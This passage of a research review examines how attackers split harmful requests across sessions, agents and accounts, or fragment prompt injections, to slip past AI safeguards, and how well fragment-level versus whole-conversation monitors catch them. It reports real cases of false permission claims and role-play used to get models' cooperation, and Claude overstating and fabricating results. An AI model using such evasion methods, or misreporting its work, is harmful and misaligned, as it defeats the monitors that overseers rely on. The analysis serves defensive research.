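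None of these studies tests an instruction scattered across several documents against both chunking and reranking. In *Divide and Inject*, the agent fetched the planted material through its tools, and the system that Zhang and colleagues attacked had no reranker. We therefore don't know how often a scattered instruction would reach the model in an ordinary company's document search.

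## Do real attackers split their work?

Some real attackers do split their work. The evidence comes from AI providers, which can read what banned users asked their models, and from security firms, which sometimes recover the records that AI tools leave on an attacker's computer.

### What attackers' prompt logs contain

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected attackers' logs and published its findings in August 2026. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). They had used the assistants to write malware, look for security flaws and run scams.

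Some attackers got past the models' safeguards by spreading risky work over several sessions and files. Talos calls this effective, but doesn't say how many attackers did it, how many logs it read, or how often splitting a request worked after the whole request had failed. The title of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, mentions only splitting, but Talos lists it as one of five methods.

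Three of the other four were ways of telling the model that the work was allowed. Attackers claimed to own the computers they were attacking, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Some wrote a general permission into the assistant's stored instructions so that it applied to every session. These claims were often enough, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding. In one case, a model objected that an email campaign was close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own customers. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that another investigation recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server, and that the attacker's tasks in those sessions also looked like authorised security testing.

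A monitor can see the whole harmful request and still accept a false claim of permission. Reading more of the conversation won't establish who owns a computer. The model can ask for proof, and in some of the logs it did, but honest security researchers also ask for help with attacks. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that this puts the models in a difficult position.

Attackers also had other ways to deal with a refusal. One switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Another had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own home network. The model objected once the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool. This had much the same effect as splitting the request, although nothing suggests the attacker planned it.

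### Hephaestus

Talos's clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that can carry out an intrusion without human help, from the first survey of the target to lasting access. It has more than a dozen agents with different roles and 15 playbooks (written procedures), each covering one stage. No agent had the full objective, so none received a task that looked like a complete attack. The operators also worded the instructions neutrally, avoiding openly hostile verbs.

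The attackers ran multiple campaigns over several months and broke into organisations mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected. It attributes this to the attackers both splitting up their work and wording their requests neutrally, but nobody has reported testing either one alone.

The neutral wording suggests an intention to avoid refusals more strongly than the division into agents does, because programmers often split legitimate systems into specialised agents too. If all the agents used one account with one provider, that provider would have received every piece of the attack, though never all in one request.

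### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Their software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks and hand them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

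Each task looked legitimate on its own. But Anthropic says "the key" was role-play, in which the operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Claude also divided some of the work itself, so at least one agent presumably knew more of the plan than the agents that carried out the parts. The false story could explain why that agent cooperated. It could also mislead a monitor that read all the tasks together, because a genuine security test involves many of the same steps.

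Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person. Anthropic doesn't say exactly what led to the detection or how many requests came before it. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group stood out because its software linked the steps into a largely automatic operation. A count of attack techniques would not have singled it out. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several actors whom the researchers rated low-risk used more.

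Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders check their own systems for an attack. The report contains none, so outsiders couldn't confirm the intrusions. Anthropic says it informed the authorities and, where appropriate, the organisations affected. Such traces would help confirm the intrusions, but they wouldn't show how the attackers divided the tasks. Outsiders would need the prompts for that, and the report doesn't include them either.

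The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work the AI did and doesn't measure the quality of that work. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

### Pieces spread over sessions and accounts

OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes the most deliberate splitting. A Russian-speaking malware developer opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for one conversation about one small improvement to the code before abandoning it and opening another. OpenAI detected the activity anyway and banned the accounts, but doesn't explain how it connected them.

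Not every piece of this work looked harmless. In one conversation, the developer asked how to make Windows' built-in antivirus program skip certain files. An administrator might have a good reason to ask this, but it is more suspicious than an ordinary programming question, so a span-level monitor might have flagged it.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a decomposition attack by another Russian-speaking operator. ChatGPT refused to write openly malicious programs, so he used several accounts to get components that were not harmful in themselves. OpenAI believes he probably assembled them elsewhere, but it couldn't observe that step. It found no evidence that its models gave him anything he couldn't have got from public sources, so the misuse uplift may have been small.

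Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the closest real-world equivalent to the benchmark comparisons between whole and divided requests. An Iranian developer used free accounts under 16 one-person organisations to build phishing pages and spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he broke the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread it over later, smaller sessions. The report gives no success rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

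The same report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

### Hiding the purpose or dividing a large job?

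The Yemeni group also had one Claude instance write code, another do research and a third review the code, as a manager would divide work among a team. This division would have been useful even if Claude had no safeguards.

A Chinese-speaking hacking group in Anthropic's report is a clearer example of attackers dividing work for ordinary reasons. A lead agent divided the work of surveying networks among many other agents, which worked at the same time. The group also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that later sessions could continue the campaign. Someone trying to hide each session's purpose probably wouldn't give it so much of the campaign's history.

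The pieces can look the same to a span-level monitor whatever the attacker's motive, but an attacker who isn't trying to hide may leave revealing pieces among the ordinary ones. One Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with military uses, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane. Yet he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and a monitor could have detected the purpose from one of those briefings.

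Using many accounts doesn't always mean splitting an attack. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade usage limits and detection while producing fake news. His software requested complete invented stories in batches, so a single request could contain the whole harmful task. Anthropic also says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning and train other models on it. They added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so every request carried a sign of the campaign's purpose. The accounts let them reach Claude and send many requests, and when Anthropic banned one large group, they moved to another.

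Attackers may also divide work among AI models because the models have different abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages. Some do this to avoid safeguards. Anthropic found a reseller platform that automatically sent requests to more permissive models if Claude would probably refuse them.

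In another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese company ran dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company advertised the service as fully human. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The company hadn't split its work into pieces, but a monitor would have needed to know what users had been told to recognise the fraud, and that information was never in the requests.

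### Which attackers do investigators see?

All these investigators work with unusual samples. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says those cases aren't typical of misuse. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, and they don't report how many of those users split their work.

Providers are also more likely to miss attackers who split their work well. Suppose 100 attackers split their work and 100 don't, and a provider catches 10 of the first group and 50 of the second. Splitters would make up only 17% of the attackers caught, although they were half of the total. An attacker who used each account once, as the ScopeCreep developer did, might look in the provider's records like a series of unrelated people with small programming questions.

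Talos's logs are less affected by this problem because they could include attackers the AI providers never noticed. But the logs come from people careless enough to expose their own files, who probably also put less effort than others into deceiving a monitor. The lack of sophisticated encoding in the logs is therefore weak evidence about more careful attackers.

### No confirmed fragmented injection

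None of these investigators describes a real case of fragmented prompt injection. Anthropic reports a successful prompt injection but doesn't describe it as fragmented. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed the passwords and access keys it held. He went on to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques with slight changes for each target.

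That attacker had little reason to split his instructions. In *Divide and Inject*, fragments rarely worked unless the attacker had adapted them to the target agent through many trial runs, which would have slowed down a campaign against 30 companies. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't mean that nobody has tried, because fragmented injections would be harder to recognise afterwards. An investigator would have to notice that several ordinary-looking texts belonged together.

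## Could a better span-level monitor close the gap?

A better span-level monitor can catch more split attacks if the fragments contain a clue, such as an odd phrase or signs of encoding. But if the fragments look exactly like normal traffic, no monitor that reads them one at a time can tell them from normal traffic, however capable it is. Hu and Wang give a short proof of this. Showing that the fragments of a particular attack contain no clue is much harder, and some of the fragments in their own tests did contain one.

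### How good are detectors at catching whole injections?

Span-level monitors have a lot of room to improve, even on unsplit attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on text that an agent's tools might return. Some of it came from *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks into which researchers can plant injections. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless tool outputs. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections, while version 2 of ProtectAI's detector caught 0.5%.

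A detector's rank on one test did not predict its rank on another well. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a test with emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs's training data had no such overlap with AgentDojo, but it contained similar material, with instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Training a detector on the kind of text it will judge can evidently help a great deal.

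Each of these injections was in one piece, and Liu used fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the detector. An attacker who adapted would probably get more injections past it.

### Harmless fragments and indistinguishable fragments

A monitor that judges one piece at a time can still catch an attack made of harmless pieces if the pieces share a distinctive feature. For example, if every piece began with the same unusual greeting, the monitor could learn to flag that greeting.

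Hu and Wang's result depends on a second condition, local indistinguishability, which compares the fragments with normal traffic by total variation distance. This is the largest difference in any event's probability between two sources. Suppose 1% of harmless messages and 3% of attack fragments contain a semicolon, and the two are otherwise alike. The probability of a semicolon differs by two percentage points, and no other event's probability differs by more, so the distance is 0.02. The distance ranges from 0, when every possible text is equally common in both sources, to 1, when no text occurs in both.

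Hu and Wang call an attack ε-locally indistinguishable if this distance is at most ε at every fragment's position. The distance depends on what the monitor can observe, so the semicolons make no difference for a monitor that records only the length of each message.

Most evidence about split attacks concerns only whether each piece looks harmless on its own. For example, guard models labelled nearly all of DecompBench's subtasks benign, but they didn't measure how much those subtasks differed from ordinary office requests.

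### Why no detector can do better

The theorem states that a detector that reads one fragment can't have a catch rate more than ε above its false-positive rate. The proof starts by writing the catch rate minus the false-positive rate as a sum over every text the detector might read. The term for each text is its frequency among attack fragments minus its frequency in normal traffic, with that difference multiplied by the chance that the detector flags the text.

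Flagging a text adds to the sum if the text is more common in attacks and subtracts from it if the text is more common in normal traffic. The best possible detector therefore flags every text of the first kind and none of the second. Its sum equals the total variation distance, which is at most ε. No other detector can get a larger sum, whether it is a list of forbidden words or the most capable language model available.

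In the semicolon example, the best detector flags every message with a semicolon. It catches 3% of attack fragments and flags 1% of harmless messages, an advantage of two percentage points. Also flagging half of the remaining messages at random would raise the catch rate to 51.5%, but the detector would then flag 50.5% of harmless messages, and its advantage would shrink to one point. The bound also limits the AUC, which can't exceed about 0.52 here.

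The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works, but it does assume that attack fragments and normal traffic each have fixed frequencies. A real service's traffic changes from week to week. Nobody has a complete list of those frequencies, so a monitor's operator doesn't know ε. The theorem also doesn't show how often real attacks come close to the limit.

### Ten chances to catch an attack

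A span-level monitor has a separate chance to catch an attack at each fragment. Suppose an attack has ten fragments, and the monitor flags 3% of attack fragments and 1% of harmless messages. If the fragments are independent, all ten pass about 74% of the time (0.97^10), so a monitor that raises an alarm at any flagged fragment catches about 26% of attacks. It also flags about 10% of harmless ten-message sequences, since all ten messages pass about 90% of the time.

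The advantage has grown from two points to almost 17. Small clues add up, so an attacker takes a risk with every extra fragment that doesn't perfectly imitate normal traffic. But if attacks were as rare as in the earlier example, 100 in 100,000, the monitor would catch 26 of them and raise about 9,550 false alarms.

If the fragments contained no clue, the monitor would flag about 10% of attacks and 10% of harmless sequences, which is no better than flagging at random. Hu and Wang prove more generally that when a monitor raises an alarm at any flagged fragment, its catch rate can't exceed the sum of the false-positive rates for each fragment plus the sum of the distances. In the example, that limit is 30%. Without larger distances, the operator can raise the limit only by accepting more false alarms.

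This limit doesn't apply to a monitor that scores the fragments together.

### What a monitor can learn from two coins

Suppose each of two fragments shows the result of a coin toss. In normal traffic, the coins are fair and independent. In an attack, they are still fair but always match. A monitor that looks at one coin sees heads half the time in both cases, so the distance is 0 and no single-fragment detector can tell them apart. A monitor that looks at both coins can flag every match, which catches every attack but also flags half of the harmless pairs.

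With more pairs, the false alarms almost disappear. A monitor that raises an alarm only when all ten pairs match would still catch every attack, and its false-positive rate would be about 0.1%, because ten independent pairs all match by chance only once in 1,024 cases.

In this example, the monitor has to see all the pieces, but it also has to compare the coins and look for the right relationship between them. If it only counted how often heads came up, it would find about half in both normal traffic and attacks.

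In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result about whole agents. In their example, one agent sends a number to a second agent and stops. The second agent runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, but together they are unsafe if the numbers match.

So no list of approved agents can be right for every pair. Suppose the senders are numbered A1 and A2, and the receivers B1 and B2. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so all four belong on the list. But that list also allows A1 with B1, which is unsafe.

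Franco and Gershenson point out that a group of agents, viewed as a whole, is one bigger agent. If its memory is limited, a verifier can in principle check everything it might do, but in the worst case this would take impractically long. The model is idealised, and it concerns agents tested separately, not messages that look harmless. Anyone who could read the second agent's program would find the dangerous part. The result therefore shows why separate tests of behaviour aren't enough, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary agents become dangerous together.

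### What happened as the clues disappeared

Hu and Wang wanted to measure how monitors fail as fragments become more ordinary, but they had reason to distrust existing tests. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records, a classifier that used only the length of each record had an AUC of 0.94. When they matched the lengths of attacks and harmless cases, its AUC fell to chance.

They therefore built a test in which the fragments always assembled into the same data-stealing program, but the amount of evidence in each fragment varied. In some versions, the monitor could follow data from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, or the fragments contained strings that looked encoded. In the hardest version, the fragments were ordinary-looking sentences.

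One monitor followed the path of the data. Its AUC was 1 while the path was visible and 0.5, no better than chance, once it wasn't. Another monitor used statistics about each fragment, such as its length and vocabulary. Its AUC was between 0.86 and 1 when the fragments looked encoded, but about 0.60 when they looked like ordinary sentences. A third monitor examined the assembled fragments and scored 1 throughout, but its task was easy because the researchers had put a marker on the pieces.

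A similar test in AgentDojo used the trained detector that comes with it. When the attack was only split, the detector still had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 on single fragments. The AUC fell to about 0.50 when the fragments were locally benign. The detector's average score was 0.046 for these fragments and 0.049 for harmless tool outputs.

Joining the fragments into one text left the AgentDojo detector's AUC at about 0.50. For network packets, joining the pieces in the right order was enough to reveal a known signature, but the AgentDojo detector wasn't designed to look for a connection between the fragments. Another monitor, which checked whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object, scored 1.

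That perfect score depends on which harmless cases the test included. The parts of a long manual also fit together, so this kind of monitor might flag them too.

The detector that failed was also weak. *AgentDojo* uses a ProtectAI classifier and reported in 2024 that the classifier raised too many false alarms. In Liu's comparison, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector caught almost none of the whole injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Its failure on fragments that look harmless on their own is therefore weak evidence about what a better detector could do.

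### A gate that knows the code

Hu and Wang also tested whether a monitor could block the attack before the assembled program ran. Their most successful defence, the decoded-view gate, is given the family of encodings the attacker used. It decodes the assembled fragments and blocks the result if it looks like a program that steals data.

The gate stopped all 50 attacks on each of four models. With 50 attempts per model, the true success rate of the attacks could still be as high as 7%. The table shows how other monitors did on one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate.

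| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All fragments and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
| All fragments and a language model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 |
| The full record, read by the AgentDojo detector | 10 |
| All fragments, decoded with knowledge of the encoding family | 50 |

A monitor that flagged cases at random would block two or three of the 50 at this setting. Reading everything therefore helped the AgentDojo detector somewhat, but the detector still missed most of the attacks.

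Hu and Wang call the gate a "diagnostic ceiling" because a real defender usually wouldn't know the encoding. The gate shows that the fragments contained enough information to stop the attack if the monitor could decode them, but not how the monitor would find the right decoding.

The language model in the table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had one attempt per case to find the hidden content, and its guesses were mostly useless. The researchers also asked it whether the fragments seemed to hide something, and its answer was yes for 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless cases. That false-positive rate is far too high for blocking, but the 42-point gap shows that the model could partly distinguish attacks from harmless cases. A stronger model with more attempts might do considerably better.

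The gate was also easier to set up in the test than it would be in practice. Most of the harmless traffic contained no code, and none of it scored above 0.120, while the attacks scored 1.240. Any threshold between those values separated the two perfectly. The researchers also tested harmless programming work, which scored 0.897 on average. The gate could still separate it from the attacks, but only with a much higher threshold.

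### Detecting code without decoding it

Hu and Wang also trained a monitor only on normal traffic, with no information about the encoding. It checked whether the combined fragments contained unusual amounts of program code. Its average AUC was 0.874, which shows that combining the fragments revealed something the statistical monitor had missed.

It worked much less well as a practical alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 6% of the attacks, and at 5% it caught 25%. A monitor that looks for code also has trouble when the harmless work is programming. In a separate test on such work, a similar check had an AUC of 0.09, because the harmless code looked more like code than the attack did.

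A harmful instruction in ordinary language contains nothing that such a monitor can detect, and the AUC in that case was 0.406, worse than guessing. Hu and Wang do not say what a monitor should look for when the pieces combine into a harmful plan or a false belief instead of a program.

### Did the fragments really contain no clues?

The theorem applies only to fragments that are close to indistinguishable from normal traffic. A high AUC proves that the fragments differ from normal traffic, but an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that they meet this condition, because the detector may have missed a difference. Hu and Wang acknowledge this and didn't directly estimate the distance between fragments and normal traffic.

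Several of their results show that clues remained. In the main test, the statistical monitor's AUC of about 0.60 on the ordinary-looking sentences implies a distance of roughly 0.1 or more, if the estimate is accurate. A monitor could then have an advantage of about ten percentage points on a single fragment, which isn't negligible.

In the clearest case, the test of the monitor that looked for code in the combined fragments, a better span-level monitor would have closed the gap completely. The statistical monitor did no better than chance when it read one fragment at a time. But each fragment contained a piece of the program, and a simple check for code in single fragments had a perfect AUC of 1. The researchers used the weaker monitor on purpose, to study the effect of the encoding, so this test shows the limits of that monitor, not the limit in the theorem.

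Another test varied the number of fragments. With two, three or five, the span-level monitor had an AUC of 0, meaning it rated every attack as less suspicious than every harmless case. The fragments must therefore have been distinguishable from the harmless ones. With ten fragments, the AUC rose to 0.972 and the monitor caught 90% of the attacks, so dividing an attack more finely doesn't necessarily hide it better.

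An attacker can reorder the fragments or mix in harmless decoys, but the decoded-view gate still reconstructed the program when the researchers tried these changes. They also repeated the main comparison with a second published encoding method, and again only the gate blocked the attacks.

The main experiments used three fragments within a single run, and the fragments always formed a program that steals data. These experiments don't cover attacks that last for weeks or attackers who fully adapt to the monitor. The theorem doesn't depend on any of these details, but the evidence that someone can build an attack close to its limit does.

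### Measuring what the answers reveal together

When a user combines a model's answers elsewhere, the provider can't inspect the result. To judge the risk, it would have to estimate how much someone could learn from all the answers together.

Whether a better span-level monitor could close the gap depends on how much the answers add to the attacker's knowledge, so counting permitted pieces doesn't settle it. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who knows which letters to ask for already has the text, as Glukhov and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper on Mosaic Prompts.

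*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measure. It distinguishes a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to work out a forbidden answer. A jailbreak either produces the output or doesn't, but an inferential adversary can make partial progress with every reply, even if the model never writes anything forbidden.

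The measure compares the probability the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after the conversation. It divides the later probability by the earlier one, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the later probability. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but an attacker who is 90% sure is far more dangerous. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

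The researchers tested the idea on 744 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, chosen because guard models flagged them. Small attacking models could ask much larger models up to six questions, with filters on both prompts and answers. On average, decomposition gave the attackers more information than PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting its prompt, and triggered the filters less often. The models are now old, and gaining confidence in one of four given answers is easier than carrying out a harmful project.

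### A limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues defined what a safe system must guarantee. The system may change or withhold the model's answers, and it must keep the expected leakage over a given number of answers below a chosen limit. The limit must hold for every attacker in a specified set, whatever questions they ask.

The choice of that set matters because a limit that holds for beginners may not hold for an expert who needs only one missing detail. "Expected" means the guarantee covers the average over the system's random choices, so a low limit still allows an occasional large leak.

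One of their theorems covers attackers who ask each question in a separate session, so the system can't take earlier answers into account. If each answer leaks at most 0.01, 100 answers together leak at most 1, plus an amount that depends on connections between the answers. The actual leakage could be much lower, for instance if many answers repeat the same facts.

The information that answers reveal only in combination can be the most important part of a leak. Suppose the secret is either "yes" or "no". One answer shows the result of a random coin toss, and the second shows the same side if the secret is "yes" and the opposite side if it is "no". Together the answers reveal the secret, but a filter that measured the leakage of each answer separately would find zero both times, because neither reveals anything alone.

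According to Glukhov and colleagues, the extra amount disappears if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. They suggest the answers could be independent in this way when they all follow from a single fact. Even then, a provider that wants to keep the total for 100 separate sessions below 1 has to limit each answer to 0.01, including answers to people who ask only one question.

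The number of questions an attacker needs also depends on how much the service shows with each answer. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) studied this for jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack on seven models. Attackers needed about a thousand queries if they could see only the answer, about a hundred if they could also see the scores the model gave to possible next words, and a few dozen if they could see its full reasoning. The numbers may be quite different for decomposition attacks, which the paper didn't study.

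### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple system that meets the guarantee. It gives the model's real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise sends a safe reply with no useful information. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the system can give the real answer only 10% of the time. An honest user would get 10% of the usual benefit if the safe replies are worthless to them.

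Someone who asked the same question ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the real answer at least once. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the limit of 0.05 applies to one answer. To extend the limit to ten answers together, the provider would have to lower the probability of giving the real answer each time, which would make the service even less useful.

A cleverer system could treat different questions differently, but a second theorem limits how much an honest user can learn from any system that meets the guarantee. A locksmith and a burglar may need the same facts about a lock, so a system that hides those facts from the burglar also hides them from the locksmith. A user whose question is unrelated to the harmful answer may lose nothing. The theorem gives only an upper bound on what a user can learn, and it doesn't cover uses of a chatbot other than getting information,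 such as improving the style of a letter.

To apply these results, a provider would need to know what its attackers already believe and how much they could learn from its most revealing answer. It can't observe either in ordinary traffic. It would also have to specify in advance which answers count as harmful, which is easier for a multiple-choice test than for everything people ask a chatbot.

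## How much does a monitor gain by reading the whole conversation?

In the few direct comparisons, monitors that read more of the conversation generally caught more attacks. But the gain depended on what the researchers asked the monitor to judge, and many monitors became worse at recognising harm as the text grew longer.

### Judging the answer together with the question

Anthropic's older safeguard used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and reconstruction attacks got past both. The answer classifier never read the prompt, which is a problem when the prompt changes what the answer means. For example, if a user asks for a walking tour of London but tells the model to write "Paris" for "London" and give the streets French names, anyone who reads only the answer will take it for a tour of Paris.

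Cunningham and colleagues tested a replacement called an exchange classifier, which first reads only the prompt. While the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of words with the prompt and the answer so far, and it can stop the answer partway through. The system stores its results for the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text with every batch.

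To compare the systems, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards of up to $35,000 for ways around them. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half.

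Two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found about four in 226,000 queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery was independent, the exchange classifier would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time. Attackers also took longer to break the exchange classifier. They found four attacks on the older system that worked on all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

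The two systems also differed in more than how much text they read. The older system judged answers with a small model, while the exchange classifier used a larger one, which may have been better at recognising harm even without the prompt. They also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this made much difference. The researchers don't report how many of the vulnerabilities involved split requests, so the test doesn't show how much the exchange classifier helps against splitting in particular.

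### Making the check affordable

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older system. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheaper classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only leads to a second check. The first classifier sent about 10% of the traffic to the second.

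They then replaced the lightweight classifier with an activation probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small program trained to recognise harmful content from those numbers. The model has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about eight billion.

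A probe may have another advantage against split attacks, because the activations at each token also depend on earlier text. If those activations represent the combined meaning of scattered fragments, the probe might detect it without joining or decoding the fragments itself. The researchers didn't test this directly, but they found that the probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

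In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The system then combines the classifier's score with the probe's. The table gives costs as a percentage of the older system's.

| System | Running cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
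| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. It flags 0.05% of queries, so it would refuse one in 2,000, or 5,000 a day on a service with ten million daily queries. This rate is far below the 5% and 10% false-positive rates common in research on monitors.

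All three newer systems judge the answer together with the prompt. Between them they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time, so this is stronger evidence than the first comparison. But the researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, so reading the whole exchange may not account for all of the improvement.

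The final system wasn't clearly safer than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, and the attackers found one, after 30 hours of work. Nobody in the reward programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either system, but experts outside the programme later found such attacks against the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through, however good the classifier was.

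### Single messages and whole conversations

The best comparison of monitors with narrow and wide views comes from Pramod and colleagues, who built a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. For the decomposition attacks, they started from harmful tasks that earlier researchers had divided into three to thirteen requests. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and made up the tools' outputs. The benchmark also includes conversations with prompt injections from *AgentDojo*, harmless tasks, and conversations in which the agent refused.

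They tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 using language models with different instructions and three using guard models. The table shows four of the 14, all using Gemma 4. The last first picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation, then judges only those and the user's opening message.

| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message at a time | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
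| The conversation so far | The purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quotations from the conversation so far | How suspicious the agent was | 0.953 | 0.990 |

On decomposition attacks, reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to 4%, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. It raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.960, which looks like a small gain because the single-message monitor was already good. The AUC rose for all nine models that ran both versions, by between 0.033 and 0.089.

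With a false-positive limit of 2%, most of the main monitors had no usable threshold on Gemma 4, because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest possible score. Even with a limit of 10%, the single-message monitor's catch rate on decomposition attacks was fragile, because in 12% of random resamplings of the data, no threshold kept its false positives within the limit.

The fourth monitor did about as well as the one that judged the agent's action using the full conversation. So a monitor may need access to the whole conversation but not have to consider all of it at once, as long as it can find the relevant parts.

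### What the agent's actions gave away

The monitor in this test read the agent's messages, not the user's, and in these conversations the agent's actions revealed harm that was hidden in the requests. A request can be vague about its purpose, but an agent that carries it out has to name a recipient, open an account or send a file. The earlier DecompBench results give reason to expect a single-message monitor to do badly on decomposition attacks, but the guard models there were judging the separate requests when they labelled about 97% of them benign.

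Many of the actions were also harmful in themselves. A language model that reviewed the conversations found at least one concretely harmful step in 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful ones, often well before the attack's final goal. Hu and Wang's limit on span-level monitors assumes local indistinguishability, so it doesn't apply to these attacks. The monitor also had many chances to catch an attack, because one high score was enough to flag a conversation and the harmful conversations in the main set averaged about 30 messages.

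The way the researchers made the data may also have helped the monitor. They told Gemma the attacker's overall goal so that it would understand ambiguous requests, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked it to. To see whether this made the attacks easier to detect, they had Gemma write 50 of the conversations again without knowing the goal. The whole-conversation monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, but most of its flags were on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions. The single-message monitor reads only what the agent wrote, so it would have benefited more from an agent that knew the goal, and this check doesn't show whether it did.

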